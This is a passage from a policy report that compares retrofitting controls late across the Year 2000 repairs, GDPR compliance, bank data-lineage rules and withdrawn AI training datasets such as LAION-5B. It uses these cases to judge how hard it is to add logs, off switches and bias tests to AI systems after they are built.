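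The known failures of 2020 were small, so windowing was often a sensible choice. At a 5% discount rate, paying $1 million for a full repair in 2020 equals paying about $377,000 in 2000, and an organisation that replaced the system in the meantime never had to pay for the repair. But someone had to record which pivot each program used and make sure a replacement arrived in time.

The repairs achieved their immediate aim, as nearly all essential systems kept working, but they were much less complete as a permanent solution. In February 2000 the committee said that organisations still had to replace temporary patches and deal with less important systems they had put off. It added that most fixes outside the United States simply set computers' clocks back, and that these would also need a permanent solution eventually.

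### What the repairs cost

The US government's estimates of its Year 2000 costs kept rising. According to LegiStorm's summary of a 1999 report by Congress's auditors, the expected cost for 24 major agencies was $7.5 billion, more than three times the estimate of February 1997. Only seven of the agencies tracked their actual Year 2000 spending separately, and five more tracked some of it and estimated the rest. The final figure for the federal government was about $8.3 billion.

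Large companies also raised their estimates. The Senate committee listed ten of them in its 1999 report:

| Company | Earlier estimate ($m) | Newer estimate ($m) | Newer ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna | 139 | 195 | 1.4 |
| AT&T | 300 | 900 | 3.0 |
| Bankers Trust | 180–230 | 220–260 | 1.2 |
| Cendant | 25 | 53 | 2.1 |
| Chase Manhattan | 300 | 363 | 1.2 |
| General Motors | 400–500 | 890 | 2.0 |
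| McDonald's | 8 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Merrill Lynch | 375 | 560 | 1.5 |
| Sears | 63 | 143 | 2.3 |
| Xerox | 116 | 135 | 1.2 |

Using the middle of each range, the total of the ten estimates rose 77%, from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion. AT&T accounts for about two-fifths of the increase. The committee chose these companies to show that estimates were rising, so the companies may not be typical.

These ratios are not retrofit multiples, because both estimates are for the same late repair. Nobody seems to have kept the records needed to calculate *k* for the Year 2000 work. The figures do show that an organisation planning a retrofit can badly underestimate the cost, probably because it learns how many systems are affected only as it goes through them. An employer that decides to wait because a retrofit looks cheap could make the same mistake.

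Estimates for whole countries are even less certain. The US Commerce Department put American spending by government and business at about $100 billion, the research firm IDC at $134 billion, and the consultancy Gartner at $150 billion to $225 billion. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion, and IDC estimated $320 billion. The $500 billion figure in the committee's final report came from a Newsweek journalist.

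Forecasts made before 2000 were higher still. Gartner expected $600 billion, while the software researcher Capers Jones expected more than $1.6 trillion. Jones's figure included over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages, which Gartner left out, but this difference accounts for less than a third of the gap.

Organisations had no agreed way to count the cost of Year 2000 repairs. Many estimated it at $1 for each line of code they had to check, repair and test. Much of the money came out of existing technology budgets, and some of it bought new computers that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway. A company that replaced a ten-year-old accounting system in 1998 could reasonably count either the whole price or only the extra cost of buying early.

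### Whether the money was needed

The Senate committee concluded that "the level of effort was justified". The United States had a quarter of the world's computers and experienced only minor problems, such as late Medicare payments, double charges on some credit cards and a degraded spy satellite system.

The economist John Quiggin (2004) thinks most of the money was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, he points out that places that did little also had little trouble. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small businesses did nothing. He argues that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", waiting to see what broke and then repairing it.

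Anderson had noticed the same pattern before 2000. Large British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending at least £100 million, while similar companies with similar equipment in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Cambridge's local water company was spending about £30 million, and one in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. Three weeks before the new year, Anderson concluded that none of the faults Cambridge had found would have seriously harmed it, even if everyone had ignored them until January.

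In defense of the repairs, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. Countries with older computers should also have had more trouble, because old programs were more likely to use two-digit years.

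The committee also thought that late starters had benefited from the early ones, because they could use diagnostic tools and experience that Americans had already paid for, and because multinational companies repaired their own systems abroad. Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't copy Italy. One answer is that if every country had waited for the others, there would have been no tools to borrow.

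Anderson concluded that Cambridge would have been little worse off doing nothing, but that was partly because its suppliers had done some of the work. The scanners would have failed without patches, which the manufacturers wrote for all their customers. A small business that "did nothing" may also have been running accounting software that its maker had already repaired.

It is also uncertain how much went wrong. On an official international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Organisations had no reason to publicise faults they could quietly fix. In surveys that Quiggin quotes from the US government's final report, more than 70% of companies said they had had Year 2000 faults before the date arrived, and the public had heard of almost none of them. This shows that the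 faults were real but also, as Quiggin argues, that companies could usually fix them without much harm.

Quiggin also argues that by mid-1999 officials had enough evidence to change course. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so there was little reason to expect disaster in 2000. This inference is stronger for organisations that had done little repair work than for those that had already repaired their systems, since repaired systems would have got through 1999 whether or not the danger was real.

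The most expensive misjudgement may have concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, or 10 in a million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000. If someone had tested a good sample of chips two or three years earlier, organisations could have avoided much of the work of checking the rest.

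Organizations could also repair some systems and leave others alone. The committee's 1999 report put the cost of recovering from the failure of an essential system at between $20,000 and $3.5 million, with an average recovery time of 3 to 15 days. If such a system had a 10% chance of failing, it was worth spending up to $350,000 to prevent the most expensive failure but only up to $2,000 to prevent the cheapest. These figures leave out harm to other people, such as pensioners who would have gone unpaid while engineers restored the system.

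The two sides largely agree about the most important systems. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, exempts critical systems that relied on exact timing from "fix on failure". The evidence supports repairing the central systems of banks, hospitals and benefit agencies, and suggests that much of the checking of minor devices was wasted, but it can't show how much of the total was spent on each. Australia's only official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits.

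Quiggin blames the overspending mainly on incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would save the organisation some money if all went well, but would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if a system failed. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because if nothing happened, the manager could credit the repairs.

### Which AI controls resemble a date repair

Organisations making Year 2000 repairs knew what the fault was, could test whether they had fixed it, and knew when they had to finish. People retrofitting controls onto AI systems often lack these advantages.

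A decision log shares the first two of these features. The employer with the hiring software knows the log is missing, and can test a new one by sending through 100 made-up applications and checking that all 100 appear. An off switch is similar, because the employer can turn the software off for a day and see whether recruiters cope. For controls like these, the Year 2000 work is good evidence that organisations can finish a large retrofit even after a late start, though they may pay more than they expected.

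The Year 2000 comparison is weaker for a bias test. The employer can calculate an impact ratio, but a good ratio doesn't prove that the software treats each applicant fairly. The ratio can also change whenever the provider updates the model or different people apply, while a program converted to four-digit years stays repaired. Human review is even harder to check, because a reviewer who approves every score leaves much the same records as one who reads every application carefully.

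The comparison with Year 2000 repairs mostly fails for the strongest protection of model weights. Nobody knows when a capable state will try to steal them, and a developer can pass every test and still miss the weakness that the thief finds. The comparison is weaker still for controls against dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a model, because there is no known fault to repair.

Windowing has a close parallel in AI. An employer that lowers the cut-off score for a biased hiring model is working around the fault, much as a bank did when it left two-digit years in its files. Either workaround can be good value, but both depend on conditions that will change. The bank knew what year its repair would stop working, whereas the employer may not notice when a new version of the model makes the adjusted cut-off wrong.

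Delay was also less harmful with the date fault than it can be with AI systems. The fault did little damage before 1999, so waiting mainly made the repair more expensive and more rushed. A biased hiring system can turn people away unfairly from its first day. The employer may lose very little by rejecting a good applicant, whereas a company with a broken billing system loses its own money. Managers in the 1990s therefore had reasons to do too much, while those responsible for AI systems may have reasons to do too little, even where the control is easy to build.

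Lawmakers can partly change that by setting a deadline and penalties for missing it. But they can postpone the deadline if too few organisations are ready, which nobody could do with 1 January 2000.

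## GDPR: costly changes that remained incomplete

The EU also set a fixed deadline when it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. The regulation applied from 25 May 2018, to old systems as well as new ones. Systems that didn't comply still worked after that date, so a company that wasn't ready could carry on as before and risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever was higher. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which only 10% of companies expected to comply before the law took effect.

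### What existing systems had to do

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including search terms and internet addresses. For the employer with the hiring software, that means every application, score and interview note. Its main duties are:

- It needs a legal basis for each use of the data, such as consent, a contract, a legal obligation or a legitimate business interest.
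- It has to give applicants their data on request and explain how it uses them, generally within a month.
- It has to erase an applicant's data on request, unless it has a legal reason to keep them.
- It has to decide how long it needs the data and delete them afterwards.
- It has to keep records of what it does with the data, and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours.

To comply with GDPR, a database needs to hold more than the personal data itself. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (Shastri, Banakar and colleagues, 2019) lists seven labels that each item should carry: its purpose, its expiry date, the person's objections, a history of who has used it, where it came from and who else has it, whether it feeds automated decisions, and whom it concerns. In the paper's example, a telephone number carries labels that allow its use for advertising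 and login codes, and it expires after 90 days. A company that stored only the number has to work out the missing labels for every old record.

### Following one deletion request

When a rejected applicant asks an employer to erase her data, staff first have to find it. If every record is labeled with the person it concerns, they can do this with one query. Otherwise, someone has to search the screening software, the interview-booking program and the recruiters' files. In a survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, 64% of companies handled such requests entirely by hand.

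The next step is to delete the record from the live database. Shah, Banakar and colleagues (2019) studied this step in *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems*, using Redis, a widely used database that keeps data in memory. Redis could delete a named record at once, but it was much slower to remove records that had passed their expiry date. Ten times a second, it picked 20 records at random from those with an expiry date and deleted any that had expired. If it found fewer than five, it waited for the next round. Each round found fewer expired records as they became rarer, and clearing about 25,000 from a database of 128,000 took nearly three hours. Shah and colleagues changed Redis to check every record with an expiry date, which cut the delay to less than a second.

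The applicant's data remain in the database's log, a file of past changes that Redis uses to recover after a crash, until Redis rewrites the file. The employer can schedule this, for example, every hour. Copies may also exist on other servers and in backups. If the employer restores an old backup, the deleted application will come back unless someone has kept a list of what to delete again.

Suppliers also hold copies of the data. The employer has to pass the erasure request to the company that runs the screening software, which may in turn rent storage from a cloud provider. Google told its cloud customers that complete removal could take up to 180 days. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether 180 days is acceptable.

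Even then, something may remain. If the provider trained its model on the application, erasing the record does not change the model.

### Adding the functions to working databases

The programming can be quick. Shah and colleagues added the missing functions to Redis with about 120 lines of code and settings. Shastri and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, then added encryption, expiry dates, a log of every operation, searchable labels and access controls to Redis, PostgreSQL and an unnamed commercial database. The work on all three databases took about two person-months, including some of the testing.

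The databases then ran much more slowly:

| Database | Main changes | Speed on ordinary tasks afterwards | Total storage ÷ personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | About 120 lines of code | About a fifth | 3.5 |
| PostgreSQL | About 30 lines of scripts | About half | 5.95 |
| Commercial database | Mostly settings | A third to a half | Not reported |

Logging caused most of the slowdown. If a company has to record each time someone looks at personal data, every read also requires a write. When Shah and colleagues made Redis save each log entry to disk before going on to the next operation, it ran at 5% of its original speed. Saving the entries once a second raised this to about 30%, but a crash could erase the last second of the log.

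These results are close to worst cases, because Shastri and colleagues chose a strict reading of the law and did not try to speed up the modified databases. The results also depend on the set-up. Encryption cut Redis to about a third of its speed in the first study but slowed it by only about 10% in the second. The storage figures are high partly because each test record held ten bytes of personal data and 25 bytes of labels. The same labels would add 0.025% to the size of a 100-kilobyte job application.

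The experiments were also easier than a real retrofit. A company with ten years of customer records has to search its old data and repair connected programs. The researchers had to do neither, because they filled their databases with artificial records that already had the right labels.

The slowdown also isn't a retrofit multiple, because a database designed for the GDPR would have to log and encrypt too, and nobody built one for comparison. Shah and colleagues mention a research system, Arnold, that can reconstruct its past states while running only 8% slower, though adapting it to the GDPR would be difficult. If a purpose-built database could get close to that figure, most of the slowdown would come from adding the controls late; otherwise, most would come from the controls themselves.

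### What the law added to the cost of data

Demirer and colleagues measured how ordinary companies responded to GDPR, using records from one of the world's largest cloud providers. The records show how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought each month. The main sample has about 37,000 companies, nearly half of them European.

The researchers compared companies that used only European data centres with companies that used only American ones, leaving out those that used both. They matched them by industry and by how much they used the cloud before the law. They then calculated:

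effect of the law = change among European companies − change among American companies

The two groups had followed similar trends before May 2018. In the second year afterwards, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than if they had followed the American trend. (The 26% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to about 23% less data.) The European companies may not have deleted anything, since storage could have grown in both groups, but more slowly in Europe.

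To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues looked at the balance between computing and data. In their model, a company chooses that balance according to what each one costs:

computing ÷ data = *A* × [(1 + *λ*) × price of data ÷ price of computing]^*σ*

Here *A* describes how the company works, *σ* is how easily it can replace data with computing or the reverse, and *λ* is the extra cost that the GDPR adds to data. *σ* is estimated at about 0.4, which means that companies can't easily swap the two. At that value, a company that starts to use 7.6% more computing for each gigabyte it stores, while prices stay the same, is behaving as if data had become 20% more expensive.

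The average increase was 20%. It was 25% for the smallest fifth of companies and 13% for the largest fifth, which fits the complaint that compliance is harder on small firms. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed the way European companies combined data and computing after 2018.

The 20% rise in the cost of data increased these companies' combined data and computing costs by 3.7%, because data made up only 19% of that spending. As a share of all production costs, the increase was about 0.5% for software companies, 0.15% for other services and 0.06% for manufacturers. Across these industries, that comes to roughly €16 billion a year.

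These figures measure a continuing cost, which a company pays for as long as it holds personal data, and a company founded in 2019 would pay it too. They are not retrofit multiples, because the study estimates the effect of having the law, not the added cost of complying late. Every company in the sample was already a cloud customer two years before the law took effect, so the study had no newly built systems to compare with the old ones. Demirer and colleagues leave the fixed costs of compliance to future research, and those would include much of the retrofit, such as mapping where data are stored and changing old software.

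Surveys of GDPR compliance combine one-off costs with running costs. The most quoted range is $1.7 million for a small or medium-sized business to $70 million for a large one. Demirer and colleagues take this range from two sets of surveys, one by the consultancy Accenture and the other by a privacy association and the accounting firm EY. Averages in other surveys range from $3 million to $13.2 million, depending on who responded.

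The lower end of the range, $1.7 million, can't be typical of small businesses. The GDPR affects more than 20 million companies, and if each had spent that much, the total would be more than $34 trillion, over twice the euro area's yearly output. Companies with privacy departments are more likely to answer surveys about privacy spending than small businesses that only keep a mailing list. The surveys also don't report what the same controls would have cost if they had been included at the design stage.

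### Benefits that the cost studies omit

Demirer and colleagues measured the GDPR's costs to companies but not its benefits to consumers. In Walsh's *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*, Demirer says that a full comparison might overwhelmingly favour the law.

Some of what the study counts as a response to higher costs may be a benefit. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which leaves less for thieves to steal. The cloud records don't show what kinds of data the companies gave up, so the 26% could include both useless copies of customers' addresses and measurements that would have improved a product. Demirer and colleagues doubt that most of the data was unused, because processing fell as well.

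The law also gave regulators more information about data breaches. Shastri and colleagues report that regulators received 945 breach notices in the six months before the GDPR and 89,271 in the twelve months after it began. The monthly rate rose almost 50-fold because companies had to start reporting breaches, not because breaches became that much more common. These records help people decide which further controls are worth paying for, but they don't appear as a saving in any company's accounts.

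Figures for compliance spending also leave out the loss to European users when a service withdrew. A few services, including Instapaper and Klout, withdrew from Europe instead of changing their systems.

### How many websites comply

Cookie banners are the easiest part of GDPR compliance to check from outside. Websites use cookies, small files stored in a visitor's browser, to track people for advertising. An older EU law requires consent for this, and the GDPR tightened the standard for consent.

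Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019, 16 months after the law took effect. All used one of five popular consent tools. A program checked whether each site met three minimum conditions:

- Visitors had to do something to consent, such as click a button, instead of merely continuing to use the site.
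- Rejecting all tracking took no more clicks than accepting it.
- No optional box was already ticked.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. About a third treated actions such as scrolling as consent, half had no button for rejecting everything, and 56% pre-ticked optional boxes. Nouwens and colleagues call 11.8% a maximum, because a site could pass and still break the law in ways the program couldn't detect. Studies reviewed in *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) found that many sites keep collecting data after visitors refuse.

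A newer audit, *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), found slow improvement. It used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 sites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives missed about half of all banners. The study's program also overlooked roughly a third of the banners that lacked a reject button, so the true share may be lower.

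The compliance rates of 11.8% and 30.7% cannot be compared directly, because the first study applied three tests to popular British sites with commercial consent tools, while the second applied one test to a much wider range of sites. But both found that most sites failed, and the second did so more than six years after the deadline. By contrast, organisations had repaired nearly all essential systems by 1 January 2000.

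### An archive without a delete function

GDPR compliance also required changes less visible than banners, such as deleting old data. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data in an archive that had no deletion function. The archive included bank statements and pay details, some of them years old. Inspectors had first objected in 2017. When they returned in March 2019, the company had begun preparing a solution but still could not show that it had deleted the old data.

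The company challenged the fine, and the dispute shifted from its archive to whether an authority could fine a company without first showing which manager was at fault. German courts disagreed on this. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority could, if the company had broken the rules intentionally or negligently. More than four years after the fine, the German courts still had to apply that ruling to the case.

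Facebook had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2021, privacy engineers in its advertising division wrote a memo to the company's leaders, and the news site Vice later published it. The engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" (quoted in MediaWell's *Facebook doesn't know what it does with your data*). Facebook had built systems with "open borders", so data collected for one purpose could flow into many others.

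According to Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*, the engineers wrote that Facebook therefore could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose". Keeping such a promise is one of the GDPR's basic requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Leak reveals Facebook data management at odds with GDPR* reports that the part of the planned solution for users who opt out would take "multiple years" to build.

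The leaked Facebook memo may overstate the problem, since engineers who want a budget for a large project have a reason to describe it starkly. A Facebook spokesperson said it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the memo that the company couldn't comply with privacy law, according to IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data*. But the obstacle the memo describes is plausible. Once a system has mixed unlabeled data from many sources, engineers can't tell which records they may use for which purpose, and labeling the records later means tracing each one to its source.

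### Old architecture, unclear law and weak enforcement

Deutsche Wohnen built its archive without a delete function, and Facebook built its data systems without purpose labels. The law later required these functions, and neither company could add them quickly. Including them from the start would have avoided much of the work, which supports building controls in early.

The cost of retrofitting explains much less about noncompliant cookie banners. Companies created most consent tools in response to the GDPR, so this software was new. At least four of the five tools Nouwens and colleagues studied could produce a banner that passed their test, since some websites had set them up to do so. A few sites may have been running outdated versions, but most could have complied by changing their settings.

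In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from the first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Sites that sell targeted advertising therefore had a reason not to use a lawful banner, which costs little to install but may cost them a good deal of revenue.

Many websites also fixed their consent banners soon after someone threatened to enforce the law, which suggests that they did not need a new architecture to comply. In May 2021 noyb, a privacy group, complained about 500 websites that used the consent tool OneTrust, and by August 42% of them had fixed their banners. At the end of that year the French regulator fined Google and Meta for making it harder to reject cookies than to accept them. By Dimova and colleagues' measure, 16% more French sites complied by March 2022, and another 22% by September.

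Compliance also varies between countries. In 2024 the share of banners with a reject option ranged from 14% in Bulgaria to 61% in Denmark, a gap that is hard to attribute to software because websites in both countries can buy the same tools. Countries whose regulators had brought more cases tended to have higher shares (a correlation of 0.42). But Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere. Many regulators lack the staff for cases against large companies that take years.

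Unclear law accounts for another part of the gap. The correlation with published guidance was stronger, at 0.62, which suggests that some website owners wanted to comply but did not know how. Regulators contradicted each other about whether the accept and reject buttons had to appear on the same page. But guidance wasn't always enough. In France, compliance jumped only after the fines, not after the regulator published its recommendations in 2020. The correlations may also partly reflect attitudes to privacy, since a country where people care about privacy is likely to have both an active regulator and more careful companies.

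The GDPR's vague wording on deletion directly affects engineering. A company that reads "undue delay" as a few seconds may have to redesign its database, while one that reads it as six months can wait for old backups to expire. Building early doesn't help a company that has to guess which reading a court will adopt, and may leave it with the wrong design.

The rules are still changing. In October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR and related laws, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data but change the rules on third-party cookies, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Dimova and colleagues favour a proposal that would let people set their cookie choice once in the browser, which would pass it to every site. If that becomes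 law, a company that perfected its cookie banner in 2018 may have to replace it, and regulators will be able to focus on a few browser makers instead of millions of websites.

We can't say how much each cause contributed to the GDPR's overall incompleteness, because the audits cover mostly banners and the evidence on old architecture comes from a handful of companies. For the employer with the hiring software, the labels are probably the safest early investment, because whatever the legal deadline for erasing an application, the employer has to know whose it is, why it was kept and who else has a copy.

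## Cleaning up old data in banks and AI training sets

An employer can easily label a job application on the day it arrives, but ten years later there may be nobody left to ask about it. An old file often doesn't show where its contents came from or what the people in it agreed to, and even its column headings can be ambiguous. In a bank's records, "exposure" might mean the amount the bank has lent or the most it has promised to lend. Other departments and companies will also have made their own copies of the data.

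### One customer in three systems

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, defines data lineage as the ability to trace data from its origin to its final use (*Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, 2026).

Suppose a bank has lent €4 million to a building company, Brandt Ltd, but its loan system lists Brandt as a retailer. The bank's trading system, which holds a €3 million contract with the same company, has the same mistake because a clerk copied the entry by hand. Every night a third system collects both entries for a report on how much the bank could lose in each industry.

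When someone corrects the loan system, €4 million moves to construction in the report, but €3 million stays under retail. If an analyst then corrects the reporting system directly, the trading system overwrites the correction that night. To fix the error everywhere, staff need to know that the trading entry began as a copy and that "Brandt Ltd" in one system is "J. Brandt Limited" in the other.

Sorting out old customer records would take minutes if they had a shared customer number and a note of where each entry came from. Without these, an analyst can still sort out one customer's records with a few phone calls, but a large bank has millions of customers.

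### Banks ten years after their deadline

The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems were inadequate for managing their risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee published 14 principles, known as BCBS 239, with 11 for banks and three for their supervisors. The committee gave the largest banks until 2016 to be able to produce accurate, complete risk figures quickly, even in a crisis.

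The latest count is in the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Using data from June 2022, supervisors judged only 2 of 31 banks fully compliant, and no principle had been fully implemented by every bank. Three banks had been fully compliant at the end of 2017, according to *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, but the Committee found none in its 2020 report. The work was still unfinished in April 2026, according to Kutler's *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026).

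The 6% makes the banks look worse than they are. Supervisors score each principle from 1 to 4, and most banks received a 3 or a 4, where a 3 means that only minor work remains. A bank counts as fully compliant only if it gets a 4 on all 11 principles. If every bank had an 80% chance of a 4 on each principle, independently of the others, only about 9% would be fully compliant.

Progress has been slow, though. Kutler reproduces figures from the accounting firm PwC showing that the average score rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Scores on some principles fell, perhaps partly because supervisors inspected more closely and the pandemic exposed existing weaknesses.

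The Basel Committee attributes the delays partly to old, fragmented systems and manual processes. Several banks still had no common data definitions or complete data lineage. It also blames management, saying that boards paid too little attention and banks often underfunded the work. Several banks failed to see how much one project depended on another.

The job has also grown since 2013. Supervisors want more detailed data more often, and many banks have extended their programmes to more subsidiaries and more kinds of risk. A bank that buys another bank takes on a second set of customer records that uses different definitions, so the buyer's data lineage can become incomplete again after years of work.

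All 31 banks are among the world's largest, and the Committee could not compare them with a bank that had good data lineage from the start. The results therefore show that late data repair is slow, but not how much of the delay an earlier start would have avoided. Some countries also never made the principles binding. The Committee now urges supervisors to use stronger measures, such as requiring extra capital or limiting payouts to shareholders.

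### Citigroup's repairs

In the summer of 2020, Citigroup accidentally sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. That October, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered the bank to improve its risk management, internal controls and data governance. Citigroup was also fined $400 million. Banking Dive reports that staff had made the payment manually, and that the OCC demanded a redesign of Citi's data architecture so that more transactions could go through without manual steps.

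In July 2024 the regulators fined Citi almost $136 million more for making too little progress on data quality and risk controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). Jane Fraser, Citi's chief executive, admitted that in some areas "we have not made progress quickly enough" (quoted by Banking Exchange). The OCC also told Citi to show that it was devoting enough money, people and technology to the work. The OCC withdrew that requirement in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in place.

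American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* says Citi spent a little under $3.5 billion on risk-management improvements in 2025, more than a quarter of its 2024 profit. The two fines total $536 million, less than a sixth of that, so fines of this size alone would not make such a repair worthwhile for a bank.

The $3.5 billion isn't enough to calculate how many times more expensive retrofitting was than building the same systems properly in the first place, because nobody has estimated what Citi would have paid to do that. The total also covers data, standardising controls and automating manual work, some of which any large bank would have needed anyway.

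In January 2026, Citi told investors that more than 80% of its programmes were at or nearly at their target (Citi, 2026). A month earlier, its finance chief had said that data, especially for reports to regulators, still needed the most work. According to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026), Citi hopes to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 and have the 2020 orders lifted, more than six years after they took effect.

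New errors can still appear in repaired systems. Butcher's *This could be good news for Citi people* describes a Reuters report from November 2026 that Citi had recorded some trades wrongly and so understated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion. Regulators use risk-weighted assets to decide how much capital a bank needs. Citi replied that it had fixed the problem and added capital, and that the unit had stayed above the legal minimum throughout. The mistake reportedly came from using an internal risk model that regulators had not approved, so it is weak evidence about repairing old data.

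### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

A bank at least controls every system that holds Brandt's record, but researchers who publish a dataset for training AI control only the original. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep, change or share it.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) followed two datasets after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's large collection of face photographs. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the images and how others used them.

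Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or one of its derivatives, meaning datasets and models that other people had made from it. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, which scales up to roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. Some of this work had probably started before the withdrawal, but the researchers regard their counts as minimums because they know of no systematic way to find every derivative.

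Most of this use came through derivatives. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two datasets containing its images were still available. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public archives, and five of its derivatives were copies that other researchers had made to remove errors.

The withdrawals also removed information that users needed. The MS-Celeb-1M licence, which allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution, had been on the website that Microsoft took down. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through an official channel. A student who came across a copy in 2020 could easily have missed both statements. Keeping a web page with the licence and the reason for the withdrawal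 would have cost almost nothing, though it wouldn't have stopped people who didn't care about either.

Research papers are easier to trace than datasets because their reference lists record their lineage. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) starts from 39,449 retracted papers and a database of 210 million publications, and uses reference lists to find papers that cite a retracted one directly or through another paper. Yet researchers still cite retracted papers, and some resist when told they have done so. Even when lineage identifies the affected work, someone still has to persuade its owners to change it.

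### The removal and return of LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that they had found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the list, according to Fortune (2023). LAION had filtered the links before publishing them, but these had passed the filter and had to be dealt with after release.

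LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, more than eight months later, on 30 August 2024. Two child-protection organisations, one British and one Canadian, supplied 16.2 million hashes, which are short codes calculated from an image file or a link. LAION compared these, and a further list from Stanford, with the hashes of its own entries. It found and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone opening them (LAION, 2024). Many of the links were probably already dead, since Stanford had confirmed only 1,008 as working.

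This was possible because LAION already had hashes for its images. It had calculated them in early 2023 to detect anyone swapping the image behind a link to corrupt a model's training. Without them, LAION would have had to download billions of images again, and many would no longer have been available.

Hashes of this kind change if someone resizes or edits a picture, so they find only exact copies of images that investigators already know. LAION therefore also removed entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This removed 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, about 29,000 for every matching link. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, or 3%. LAION could discard so much harmless material because 5.5 billion entries remained.

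LAION took down the copies it knew of and could reach, and urged everyone else to delete theirs or switch to the new version. People who still hold the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed. Removing harmless entries along with the illegal links also means that nobody can use this comparison to find the illegal ones, which are hidden among millions of others. LAION removed nearly all the links to known illegal images from its own version, but it can't tell how many people have cleaned their copies, and cleaning a copy doesn't change a model already trained on it.

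### When to clean, delete or leave old data

Much old data isn't worth repairing. A bank gains little by correcting the industry code of a customer who closed an account in 1998. As a rough rule, checking a record is worthwhile when:

chance that it is wrong × chance that someone will rely on it × harm from the error > cost of checking

Suppose a bank pays $5 to check a record, 10% of its records are wrong, and relying on a wrong one does $200 of harm. The bank should then check only records that have more than a 25% chance of being used, probably including those of current borrowers but not those of most closed accounts. If it doesn't know the error rate, it can check 400 records at random for $2,000 and estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

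For records in between, a bank can leave the data as they are and allow for the errors. The Basel Committee calls such measures compensating controls, and advises more caution with figures based on data with known faults. For example, until the bank has traced all its builders, it might assume that it could lose 10% more in construction than its report shows. Allowing for errors is much cheaper than rebuilding the bank's systems, but it works only if staff know which figures are unreliable.

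Leaving old data alone is also safe only until someone finds a new use for it. An archived file of loan decisions can be harmless for years, until someone trains a credit model on it. The Committee points out that AI tools depend on good data, which many banks still lack.

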